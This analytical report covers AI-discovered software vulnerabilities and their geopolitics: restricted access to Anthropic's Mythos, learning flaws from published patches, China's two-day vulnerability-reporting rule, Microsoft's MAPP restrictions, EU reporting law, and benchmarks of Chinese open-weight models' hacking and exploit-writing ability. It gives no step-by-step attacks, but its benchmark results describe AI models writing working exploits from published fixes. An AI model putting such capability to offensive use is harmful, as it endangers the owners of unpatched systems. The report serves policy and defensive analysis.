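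The first attacks reportedly came from an internet address in China. That does not show who was behind them, because attackers often work through hijacked machines, as in the campaigns the United States cited to justify its router ban. The same thing later happened with this flaw. According to ThreatRoundup's *CISA Gives Agencies Two Days to Fix the HFS Bug Behind GT13* (2026), an unidentified group that the security firm GreyNoise calls GT13 took over an HFS server and used it as a relay, so anyone tracing those attacks would have arrived at another victim's server.

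From there the group attacked servers that manage firewalls made by the Israeli company Check Point, using a different flaw that the company had disclosed in July. GreyNoise's *An Active Intrusion Campaign Against Check Point Security Management Servers* (2026) confirms activity at at least 22 organisations between 17 October and 2 November. The attackers copied firewall databases and in at least one case switched off firewall rules, according to ThreatRoundup's *GT13 Spent Weeks Inside Check Point Firewall Managers at 22 Orgs* (2026). CISA added the HFS flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 30 November. Horizon3 describes it as the first publicly known Glasswing discovery on that list.

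The order of events was different for Lantronix, whose converters connect older equipment with serial ports to modern networks. The security company Forescout runs decoy devices to attract attackers, and one of them was a Lantronix converter without the latest firmware. Attackers exploited it after Lantronix released the patch but two weeks before Forescout published details of the flaw, according to ITPro's *Hackers are exploiting flaws faster than companies can disclose them*. They may have worked backwards from the patch or found the flaw on their own.

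### How many devices are still open

The harm from a faster exploit depends on how quickly owners patch. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations needed about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. If, for illustration, owners patched half of a product's remaining unpatched devices every 55 days, the share still unpatched after *t* days would be 0.5 raised to the power *t*/55. That share would be about 99 percent on day 1, 84 percent on day 14 and 48 percent on day 59, when WannaCry struck.

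The same sum for faster and slower owners looks like this:

| Illustrative owner | Half patched after | Open on day 1 | Open on day 14 | Open on day 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that manages its computers centrally | 7 days | 91% | 25% | under 1% |
| Organisation at Verizon's 2024 rate | 55 days | 99% | 84% | 48% |
| Plants with one maintenance stop a year | 182 days | over 99% | 95% | 80% |

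The 7-day and 182-day rates are assumptions. The 7-day rate is in line with Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's update service for companies, which typically offers a patch to 90 percent of a company's devices within seven days and forces a restart on day 11.

Owners who patch quickly lose the most from faster exploits. If a company patches half its machines each week, an attacker who needed 59 days to develop an exploit would have found almost none of them unpatched, but an attacker who needs one day would find 91 percent unpatched. The slowest plants were already nearly as exposed to the slower attackers as they are to the faster ones, which is one reason to doubt that AI will make the worst-protected equipment much easier to attack.

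The calculation underestimates how many devices stay unpatched, because owners don't keep patching at a steady rate and some never start, as with the home routers still open to a flaw from 2023. It also assumes that attackers wait for the patch. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited about 29 percent of the flaws it counted for 2025 on or before the day of publication, according to GreyNoise. Those attackers didn't need the patch to learn about the flaws, and it reached defenders only after the attacks had begun.

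### What a patch does not give away

Excluded states learn little or nothing from published patches about several things:

- **Flaws that nobody has fixed.** Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* counts 88 published advisories from Mythos' findings, against about 21,000 findings that Anthropic has not sent out for review.
- **Flaws in services that run on the vendor's own servers.** The vendor fixes these itself, and customers receive no file that anyone could compare with an older one.
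- **Flaws caught before release.** No customer ever had the faulty version.
- **How to search.** A patch shows one result of a search, and says little about how someone chose where to look or sorted real flaws from false alarms.

The unfixed flaws are the most valuable to an attacker, and at the pace of fixes in Anthropic's public records, most of them will stay secret for some time. Slow repairs therefore delay what excluded states can learn from patches. Members of Glasswing keep an advantage over those states until the flaws are fixed, but the owners of the affected software also stay at risk until then.

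This hidden stock may be less dangerous than its size suggests. Of the 88 advisories, 27 have entries in the public catalogue. Mythos rated eight of those critical, but outside assessors and the software's maintainers kept that rating for only one. The search methods may not stay exclusive for long. TechRadar describes an academic test in which GPT-5.5 and other public models rediscovered some of the flaws credited to Mythos, though under controlled conditions.

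The operator of a cloud service can also repair it without releasing a patch, which a router maker cannot do. If makers move more network management from customers' buildings to their own data centres, excluded states will learn less from patches. But customers will depend more on the makers, which is what European governments dislike about Huawei.

### Free repairs for Huawei

Publishing patches also helps excluded vendors defend their products. Huawei, for example, can use fixes to shared open-source libraries for free, and neither open-source licences nor American export rules prevent this. Anthropic's donations to groups that secure open-source software therefore also help Huawei's customers.

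How much Huawei gains from published patches depends on how well it keeps track of the code it has borrowed. In 2019 the board that oversaw the British inspections reported that one release of Huawei's software for 4G base stations contained 70 complete copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. To apply a single OpenSSL fix, Huawei's engineers would have had to find and patch every affected copy. A later release contained far fewer copies, so Huawei can improve at this when customers push it.

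Even a well-organised company takes time to adopt someone else's fix. Pu and colleagues note that a fix to the main version of Linux often takes dozens of days to reach the versions people run, and that some take more than half a year because somebody overlooked them. If a maker is slow, whether it is Huawei or Cisco, the free fix also publicly reveals a flaw that its devices still have.

Shared code is only part of a product, however. Huawei's own base station software appears in nobody else's equipment, and the British inspectors found plenty of basic mistakes in Huawei's code. Fixes from Glasswing members won't help with that software unless somebody scans Huawei's products and reports the results. Cisco can use Mythos on all of its software, while Huawei benefits from Mythos only in the shared code, later than Cisco and only for the flaws that maintainers have fixed.

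Published patches weaken restricted access as a lever, but not by much so far. Maintainers have fixed few of the flaws in Anthropic's public records, and some of the affected projects probably aren't used in telecom equipment. Excluded states will learn more from patches if maintainers work through the backlog.

### Remedies and their costs

Xiao and colleagues urge defenders to install patches faster. Mozilla now releases Firefox's small updates roughly weekly instead of roughly monthly, and Microsoft releases its most urgent fixes outside its monthly round. CISA gave US civilian agencies three days to deal with the HFS flaw, but it issued that order about four and a half months after the fix.

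Companies roll out patches in stages to catch the ones that break something, so patching faster raises the risk of failures. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours. Plants can tolerate that risk less than offices can, because an update that stops a controller also stops the pump. Automatic updates suit home routers better, because their owners rarely patch by hand and a router that fails does limited harm. But automatic updates are awkward when the government distrusts the router's maker.

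Publishing less detail would slow some attackers. Microsoft already keeps its public advisories short, and the Rejetto case suggests that a full technical account can matter more to attackers than a patch. In Xiao and colleagues' Firefox test, however, Mythos Preview reproduced 14 of 18 flaws without seeing an advisory, so withholding detail would do little to slow an attacker with a capable model.

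Defenders lose more when details are withheld, because they use them to decide what to fix first and to check whether someone has already broken in. For that reason, Horizon3 publishes signs of intrusion with its research. Brief ratings can also mislead. Microsoft had judged exploitation less likely or unlikely for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws, but Mythos Preview caused crashes with 13 of them and turned one of those into a working exploit. Xiao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft may need to recalibrate the ratings, which it based on what human researchers can do.

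Many researchers prefer to delay publishing the details of a flaw while the patch spreads. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in other companies' products, normally waits 30 days after a fix, and Anthropic waits about 45. At the 55-day rate, 69 percent of devices would still be vulnerable after 30 days and 57 percent after 45. The delay helps against attackers who need the write-up but does little against those who can work from the patch. It also means fewer people can test whether the patch works.

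A maker could instead hold back the patch until more customers are ready to install it. That would leave every customer exposed to anyone who finds the flaw independently, and AI models are making such discoveries more common. The maker would also have to decide whom to warn early, and early warnings to selected partners can leak. To avoid these problems, Brumley and colleagues suggested in 2008 that a maker could send out the patch in encrypted form, wait until most devices had it, and then release a short key so that they could all install it at the same time. This would suit phones and home routers that are always online, but it would do little for a controller that can only be updated during next year's maintenance stop.

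Xiao and colleagues think reducing the number of flaws would work better in the long run than patching faster. They recommend rewriting critical components in programming languages such as Rust, which prevent many common memory errors, and adding protections that block whole classes of attack. Fewer flaws would mean fewer patches for anyone to learn from. But a rewrite takes years and can introduce new mistakes, and a plant that bought its controllers in 2015 may not replace them until the 2030s.

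## China's reporting rule and Microsoft's early warnings

Excluded states can also learn of a flaw before any patch exists. Since September 2021, China has required makers of software and hardware to report flaws in their products to the government within two days. Anyone who tells a company covered by this rule about an unfixed flaw must expect the Chinese government to learn of it. Because of that risk, Microsoft stopped giving Chinese security firms early details of flaws in its products in 2025.

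### The two-day rule

China's industry ministry, police ministry and internet regulator jointly issued the rule in July 2021. According to Duan and Xie's *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a maker that learns of a possible flaw must check it immediately, fix it "in a timely manner" and report it to the industry ministry within two days. It must also warn affected customers and the supplier of any faulty component. A maker that refuses to correct a breach can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $70,000), and the manager responsible up to 100,000 yuan.

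The report has to give the product's name, model and version, along with the flaw's technical characteristics and likely harm, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. An earlier draft also set deadlines for repairs. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2019) objected that 90 days to develop a remedy was too rigid for complex products that several companies must test together. The final rule sets a firm deadline for reporting a flaw to the government but none for fixing it.

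Researchers generally have to wait until the maker has dealt with a flaw before publishing it, and they may not release attack tools. During major national events, they need the police ministry's permission to publish at all. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* reports that they also may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai can therefore tell Cisco, but not CISA, about an unpublished flaw in a Cisco router.

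Lawyers disagree about who has to report. Duan and Xie say the rule requires only makers to report within two days and encourages others to report. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, extend the duty to network operators, a term that in Chinese law covers most companies with their own network. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, also read the rule as covering products that a company uses but does not make.

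One early case supports the broader reading. In December 2021 the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not told the ministry about a flaw in Log4j, an open-source component used around the world. Alibaba Cloud did not make Log4j, but one of its engineers had found the flaw and told the volunteers who maintain the software, as coordinated disclosure requires.

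### Where the reports go

The rule tells the industry ministry to pass reports to the police ministry and to CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC runs its own database, mainly to help defenders, and gives a group of partner organisations access to it. Cary and Del Rosso found three partners with links to hacking:

- a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency
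- Topsec, a security company that the study describes as a military contractor connected to the hack of the American insurer Anthem
- a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that studies attack and defence

An interview in The World (2024) compares China's system to Washington making all companies report flaws to CISA, then telling the CIA and the NSA to work with CISA on the database.

The Ministry of State Security also has its own database, to which 151 security companies supplied flaws in 2023, up from 15 in 2016. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from the membership requirements that these companies must employ at least 1,190 flaw researchers and hand over at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. Nobody outside has counted how many they deliver. The companies hand over flaws as a condition of membership, so the ministry would receive them even without the 2021 rule.

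Most evidence that Chinese hackers use reported flaws comes from outside the mandatory system. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that the intelligence ministry's database published serious flaws late, which suggested that hackers were using them first. Leaked chats from the Chinese security firm i-Soon mention a request to the police ministry for zero-days found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. A researcher quoted by Insurance Journal (2025) called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. China had stopped its researchers from travelling to foreign contests such as Pwn2Own in 2017, so some of their best work went to domestic contests.

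The main evidence that flaws reported under the 2021 rule are used in attacks is a 2022 Microsoft report, which said that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and that the rule was the "likely" cause. Cary and Del Rosso point out that Microsoft had less than a year of data. They established who may see the reports but did not trace a particular flaw from a mandatory report to an attack. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number can log in to the industry ministry's platform, so outsiders cannot check who reads which reports.

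The system may also help defenders. If Chinese security companies can read the reports, they can learn to recognise an attack before a patch exists. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that the companies have this access.

For industrial equipment, the rule seems to have reduced public information about flaws. CNCERT/CC's database published a few hundred flaws in industrial control products each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso suspect that the industry ministry was not passing reports on to the makers, since the database should publish a flaw once the product's maker releases a patch. Researchers may also have reported less. One foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it reported flaws in its products to the ministry but received no reports of flaws others had found in them.

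CNCERT/CC also has incident-response agreements with at least 31 foreign emergency teams. Cary and Del Rosso could not determine which countries take part or whether the agreements let CNCERT/CC collect reports of flaws there. When they asked for comment, CNCERT/CC referred them to its press-release page.

### Microsoft's programme

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security companies details of flaws in Microsoft's products before the patches come out. The companies can then update their antivirus software and firewalls in time to protect customers who are slow to patch. Members sign a contract that forbids them to take part in attacks.

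According to Moneyoval, a small news site, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPtech, in 2012 for leaking demonstration code. The leak happened nine years before the reporting rule, so it can't be blamed on a legal duty to tell the government. Any member with careless or dishonest staff could have leaked the code.

In July 2025 attackers used two flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into more than 400 servers that customers ran themselves. According to the news aggregator Particle, Microsoft linked the attacks to groups in China, including two it calls Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon. The victims included the US Department of Homeland Security and the National Nuclear Security Administration. China's foreign ministry said China opposes hacking and objected to what it called smears.

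Microsoft investigated whether a leak from MAPP had helped the attackers, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). The suspicion rests largely on timing, because Microsoft dated the first attempts to 7 July, the day before it released its first patches. But Microsoft has not published evidence that any member leaked, and there are other explanations. A contestant had broken into SharePoint at Pwn2Own in Berlin that May, so people outside the programme also knew of a way in. The first patches were also incomplete, and attackers may have studied them to find a way round. Moneyoval nonetheless treats the suspicion as fact, counting 2025 as the third major breach of the programme by Chinese members.

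ProPublica reported another possible source. Engineers in China had maintained SharePoint for years, and screenshots of Microsoft's internal system showed them fixing bugs in the version the attackers targeted. Microsoft said an engineer in the United States supervised the team. Nobody has shown that these engineers leaked anything either, but they must have known about some flaws before any MAPP member did.

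In July, Microsoft limited what the programme gives members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, and it confirmed the change on 20 August. About a dozen Chinese companies belonged, and Windows Central reports that they now get a general written description at the same time as the patch, instead of demonstration code. This removes the head start that made membership useful. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which runs Pwn2Own, called the change "a positive change, if a bit late" in Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code* (2025). Microsoft does not appear to have announced any further change in 2026.

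### Why a larger coalition leaks more

MAPP is the closest precedent for a group of vetted vendors that warn each other about flaws found by AI. Every security company that joins can protect its own customers, but each member is also a possible source of leaks. If each member independently has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking a given flaw, the chance that at least one of *n* members leaks it is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. That is about 22 percent for 50 members, roughly the size of Project Glasswing in April, and about 63 percent for 200, its size in June.

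The 0.5 percent figure is invented. Glasswing members also mostly scan their own code, so a leak at one company would not expose everyone's findings. The calculation fits MAPP better, because many companies there receive the same warning. It would also fit Glasswing if members began sharing details of flaws in common components before fixes were ready.

A legal duty to report affects the chance of disclosure much more than the number of members does. If one member must tell its government about every flaw it learns of, and obeys, disclosure is almost certain even in a group of five. That explains why Microsoft based its limits on a country's law and applied them to honest members too. On Duan and Xie's narrow reading, though, a Chinese antivirus company that hears of a Microsoft flaw would not have to report it, because it did not make the product. Microsoft apparently did not want to rely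 on that reading, and the Alibaba case gave it good reason not to.

The exclusion may now delay protection for computers in China that run Chinese security software, including those in foreign companies' local offices. Attackers who hijack these computers can use them against people anywhere. The US Commerce Department gave much the same reason for letting people report flaws to Huawei.

Western companies may also receive fewer flaw reports from Chinese researchers. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) examined disclosure data from before and after China's rules changed. Chinese researchers had been a major source of reports worldwide, and reports from certain firms had already fallen sharply after the United States put those firms on the Entity List.

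### Western vendors with business in China

Cary said in The Record's *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'* that the rule applies to any business operating in China. A Western equipment maker that operates there could therefore have to report vulnerabilities found with a restricted model directly to the Chinese government, which cannot use the model itself.

Suppose a European company makes the same controller for plants in Germany and China, and on 1 March it finds 300 flaws in the firmware with a Mythos-class model. If China's reporting rule covers the company, it has to report all 300 to the industry ministry by 3 March, and a better scanner would give it more flaws to report. A German plant that waits until its October maintenance stop to install the fixes would then run for seven months with flaws that Chinese officials could look up.

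Anthropic's ownership rule does not prevent this, because it is based on who controls the customer, and a European company with a factory in Chengdu is still under European control. Anthropic's terms bar staff in China from using the model, but their employer can send them the results. Microsoft's limits on MAPP appear to apply to members based in China, so they probably would not cover this case either.

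A company could keep the findings with a small team at headquarters and tell its Chinese subsidiary only when a patch is ready. It is unclear whether that satisfies the law if the parent has known for months. The fines are small for a large manufacturer, but the managers who would pay them personally live in China, and Chinese officials can make business difficult in other ways. The company could also sell separate firmware in China, but it would then have to maintain two versions of a product for decades.

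Some foreign companies comply. Cary and Del Rosso found a few on the industry ministry's list of companies that file flaws in their own industrial products. No member of Glasswing appears to have said publicly how it handles the two-day rule.

The rule also complicates reports to Chinese makers. If a European operator finds a serious flaw in its Huawei base stations and tells Huawei, Huawei has two days to tell the ministry. If the operator doesn't tell Huawei, it won't get a fix. Operators could protect themselves before telling Huawei, as British operators did in 2019, but only when they can do so without Huawei's help.

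### What Washington and Brussels collect

The US government keeps some flaws secret as well. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a board drawn from intelligence, military and civilian departments. The board weighs the flaw's value for spying against the harm to Americans and others who use the product, then decides whether to tell the maker. It regularly reviews the flaws that are kept secret. Agencies can leave some flaws out of the process, for example because of an agreement with a foreign partner. Keeping a flaw secret is risky because the government can lose control of it, as reportedly happened with the NSA attack tool used in WannaCry.

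The two governments differ mainly in how they obtain flaws. American agencies have to find them, buy them or rely on voluntary reports, while China can also require companies to hand them over. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) describes an Atlantic Council report that urged Washington to strengthen its supply of exploits in order to compete.

Cary and Del Rosso advise against copying the Chinese system. In 2018 and 2019 makers typically released a patch nine days after receiving a report, so CISA would have little time to make use of an early copy. Katie Moussouris, who helped pioneer programmes that pay researchers for finding flaws, warned in 2021 that a store of such reports would also attract foreign thieves.

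The European Union has run a narrower system since 11 September 2026 under the Cyber Resilience Act.

| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that makers must report | All in their products | Those that attackers are already using | None under a general duty |
| Deadline | Two days | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | None |
| Who receives the report | Industry ministry, then the police ministry and CNCERT/CC | A national response team, then teams in other affected states; ENISA at once | The maker, or any agency the finder chooses |

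A European maker that finds hundreds of flaws with AI therefore has to report only those that attackers have exploited. Attackers are known to have exploited only two of Glasswing's findings. China's rule would require a company to report every flaw in its own products, whether or not anyone had exploited it.

Security experts still opposed the European rule. In October 2023, 56 of them signed an open letter, published as R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023). They warned that dozens of agencies would hold a live list of unfixed flaws, which spies could misuse and criminals could steal. EFF, which signed, feared that governments would add the flaws to their "offensive arsenals". The signatories asked legislators to ban the use of reported flaws for intelligence and to require reports only after a fix was public.

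Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline but allowed delays in sharing reports. According to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), a maker can limit what ENISA sees at first in particularly exceptional cases. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) lets the national team that first receives a report withhold it from the others if, for example, the maker expects a fix within 72 hours or the report contains enough detail to build an attack. These provisions reduce the risk of theft but do not forbid an intelligence service from using a flaw that a national team passes to it.

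A national team may also withhold a report from another member state's team if it has good reason to doubt that the other team can keep it confidential. It may do so until the other team shows that it has fixed the problem. European legislators thus foresaw that even governments that have agreed to share could face the same difficulty Microsoft had with MAPP.

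## China's own flaw-finding AI and its countermeasures

Excluded countries learn from published patches and reporting rules only about flaws that others have already found. With a Chinese model that could search for new flaws as well as Mythos does, Chinese equipment makers would not have to wait for others to find them. Such a model would also end the lead that makes American models worth withholding. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models this capable within 6 to 12 months, and the first Chinese one took about five months.

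### How far behind the Chinese models are

Most public tests of Chinese AI cover open-weight models. These models also matter most to Huawei because it can run them on its own computers without sending its source code anywhere.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July. Each model attempted 70 separate hacking tasks, from beginner to expert level, and then tried to carry out a long attack on a simulated company network without help. The best open models were 4 to 7 months behind by July, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI cautioned that this did not show whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

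In a joint British and American test that same month, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. In one part of the test, a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models got past step 28, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

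By autumn, Chinese models had caught up with the American models of that spring. On 16 October, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated that lag from an index of hacking tests. The leading open model at the time was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A week later Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes as the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level. In December AISI compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, and neither completed the hardest one.

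| Chinese model | Closed model or models it matched | Kind of test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Separate tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | Index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | New simulated networks | 4 to 5 months |

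Anthropic's forecast was therefore slightly too cautious about the first Chinese company, though it covered many companies. AISI's simulated networks also test attacking, which is a different skill from finding flaws in a router's firmware. The Chinese models may be even closer to the American ones at finding flaws. GLM-5.3 solved 84.5 percent of CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed both on a test of exploiting flaws. Fable 5 may have scored below its ability because its safeguards block requests that look like hacking.

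Anthropic has released newer models since Mythos 5, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. A steady lead of about half a year matters more for some tasks than others. A vendor fixing fifteen years of mistakes in its firmware needs a model above a certain skill level, and Huawei can now download one, about seven months after Cisco got Mythos Preview. An attacker trying to break into well-defended networks gains more from the newest model, so the lead would be more useful to intelligence agencies than to equipment makers.

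The Chinese models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the weakest of these, but a company that has to scan many firmware versions every week might accept the weaker performance.

### What Moonshot took out

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data, so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. It also trained a version without those cuts and ran both on its own test of exploiting real flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

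| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, while Moonshot's other changes since K3 raised it by about 57. Most of the skill therefore seems to come from general ability at programming and reasoning. Anthropic had said much the same about Mythos Preview, some of whose hacking skills emerged without deliberate training. If so, a Chinese company that builds a better programming assistant will also make it better at finding flaws, even if the government doesn't ask for that.

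The scores also mean that public tests understate what Chinese developers can do. Moonshot could offer the 90.5 percent version, if it still exists, to Huawei or the government, though nothing public suggests that it has. Z.ai has already tried something like Project Glasswing. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August, it gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments, but by October Epoch AI was counting GLM-5.3 among the open-weight models.

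Downloadable Chinese models also weaken one of the better arguments for vetted access. In June, Mythos Preview's clear lead in Xiao and colleagues' Firefox test suggested that restricting it kept cheap exploits from criminals and smaller states. At the end of October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that GLM-5.3 had made working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The tests differ in their details, so the results aren't directly comparable, but within five months a downloadable Chinese model was doing the kind of work that a restricted American model had led in June.

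Uren (2026) had already argued in Lawfare in June that progress in open-weight models made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. That was premature at the time, because the US government still judged GLM-5.2 well below the best closed American models. The argument is easier to defend now, at least for an equipment maker that only wants to search its own products for flaws.

### Tulongfeng and Yitianzhen

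On 24 June, during the American suspension of Mythos 5, the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 presented two systems at a conference it organises in Beijing. Tulongfeng searches for flaws, and Yitianzhen defends networks by sorting alarms and responding to them automatically. Zhou Hongyi, 360's founder, said Tulongfeng matched Mythos.

Zhou also conceded that Chinese models were 20 to 30 percent behind American ones in basic ability. To make up for this, 360 divides the search for flaws among specialised AI agents that draw on its 20 years of records of attacks and malicious software. Zhou said that Anthropic had raised a genius hacker, while 360 had organised a professional team (Antipov, 2026, *Mythos назвали киберядерным оружием*). This approach is plausible, because Lin and colleagues' AI agents found 84 flaws in mobile core software without a restricted model.

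360's results are harder to judge. Caijing's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业* (2026), which carries 360's press text, reports 3,432 flaws in open-source code, operating systems, office software and AI agent platforms, of which Chinese regulators had confirmed 105. It says the national vulnerability database rated several as high-risk, whereas CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026) says all 105 were.

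A confirmation rate of 3 percent doesn't mean the other 97 percent were false alarms. Anthropic also had far more findings than anyone could check. But outside firms checked a large sample of Anthropic's serious findings, and 360 has published no comparable check. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Chinese Cyber Firm Claims New AI Tool Rivals Anthropic's Mythos*, notes that it remains unclear how anyone abroad could verify 360's claims or use the tools.

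Zhou's most specific examples are three flaws in Microsoft products: one in the core of Windows that had gone unnoticed for five years, one in Office for eight and one in Excel for ten. Zhou said that Microsoft had acknowledged all three. Neither CBINEWS nor Antipov gives the flaws' catalogue numbers, which would let outsiders check. If Microsoft did acknowledge them, that is better evidence than the total number of flaws, because Microsoft has no reason to exaggerate the achievements of a company that the United States has sanctioned over suspected supplies to the Chinese military.

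360 is offering the two systems first to operators of critical infrastructure and to companies that make domestic replacements for foreign technology. The first members of its alliance include the operating system makers Kylin and UnionTech, the chip designers Phytium and Hygon, and China Mobile's cloud business. Zhou presented the alliance as China's answer to Glasswing. One named member, Hillstone Networks, makes firewalls, so at least one Chinese maker of network equipment now has vetted access to a domestic flaw-finding system.

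Huawei and ZTE are not among the companies that 360 named, though its list may be incomplete, and none of the software types in its announcement is for telecom or industrial equipment. Huawei develops its own AI models, called Pangu, but does not appear to have said how well they find flaws or what it uses to search its base station software. The evidence that Chinese models could help find and fix flaws in Huawei's code is fairly strong, but there is no public evidence that Huawei has used them this way.

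### When two searchers find the same flaw

A secret flaw gives its finder an advantage only until someone else finds it. Suppose a router's firmware contains 1,000 flaws, of which an American team finds 300 and a Chinese team 200. If both teams searched at random, about 30 percent of the Chinese findings, or 60, would also be on the American list. Only the American team would know about the other 240 flaws it found. Real searches overlap more, because both teams tend to find the easier flaws.

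Researchers tried to measure rediscovery long before Mythos. In 2017 Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders find and publish about 5.7 percent of a stock of secret flaws each year. The same year Herr, Schneier and Morris, who studied flaws in browsers, phones and an encryption library, put yearly rediscovery at 15 to 20 percent. The estimates differ partly because the studies used different data, and many more people search popular open-source programs than the products in which someone has chosen to hoard flaws. A government that kept 100 flaws secret would still have about 84 to itself after three years at RAND's rate, and about 51 at 20 percent a year.

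Both estimates describe a time when people did the searching. The firmware flaw that Google's and Anthropic's models both found suggests that the rate has risen. Since April 2008 it had been in code that most hardware makers use, and nobody had reported it. Google's firmware team found it in May 2026 with its Gemini models, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it again in early September, according to The Hacker News. Both discoveries came before the flaw was public, and the project that maintains the code published an advisory on 22 October.

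One case doesn't show how often two companies find the same flaw, and these coincidences are more likely to be written about than flaws that only one company finds. Overlap is also likely to be greatest in shared open-source code, which anyone can scan. Few outsiders own Huawei's base station equipment, though, and fewer have the source code, so an American agency that found a flaw in that software might keep it secret for longer.

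Huawei does have the source code, however, which gives it an advantage over anyone who must work from the finished product. Each capable scan it runs with K3.1 Pro should let it fix some flaws that others had hoped to keep for their own use. Cisco can do the same to anyone hoarding flaws in its routers. Because flaws get rediscovered this way, neither side can count on a secret stock of them staying useful over the long term.

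The usual 90 days of secrecy before publication are also less safe when more than one company's model can find the same flaw. The firmware flaw stayed unpublished for about five months after Google found it, and during that time at least one other company's model could find it. Someone less careful could have found it with a comparable model. Makers are still adding the fix to their own firmware, one product at a time.

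### How China reads the exclusion

ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated Chinese commentary from April, describes the mood toward Project Glasswing as close to slightly grudging respect. Few observers doubted Anthropic's claims about the model, although some Chinese users call Claude the "anti-China AI". GeekPark, a technology outlet, ran an essay defending the decision to withhold the model. A Chinese security researcher using the pseudonym Wen'an thought it sensible to let large companies check their systems first.

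Analysts in China at the consultancy IDC warned that Chinese vendors were "completely excluded from this collaborative framework" and would have to find and patch on their own the flaws that Glasswing members learned of from Mythos. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals run much of the same open-source software as American ones, so their equipment would stay exposed for longer. This is partly right, because Chinese vendors get fixes to shared code only once its maintainers publish them.

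Zhou called Mythos a cyber nuclear weapon. He said China spent 20 years struggling with foreign intelligence groups that could see into its networks while it could not see them, and that Mythos threatens to make Chinese systems transparent again. AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that 360 described Mythos as a capability China must have. 360 benefits commercially from this argument because it sells the replacement, but British officials had made a milder version of it about Huawei's remote access to their networks.

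Writers for business readers focused more on the money. Founder Park, a publication for start-up founders, joked about Dario Amodei warning that evil nations would soon have the same powers, then inviting companies to pay protection money and have their values reviewed. The technology account Cyber Zen Heart read the high price of Mythos as a sign that the best models would stop getting cheaper. Founder Park also argued, more seriously, that if American companies stopped selling their best models, Chinese developers could no longer learn from the models' answers and might fall further behind. Moonshot's and Z.ai's results since then suggest that this has not happened yet.

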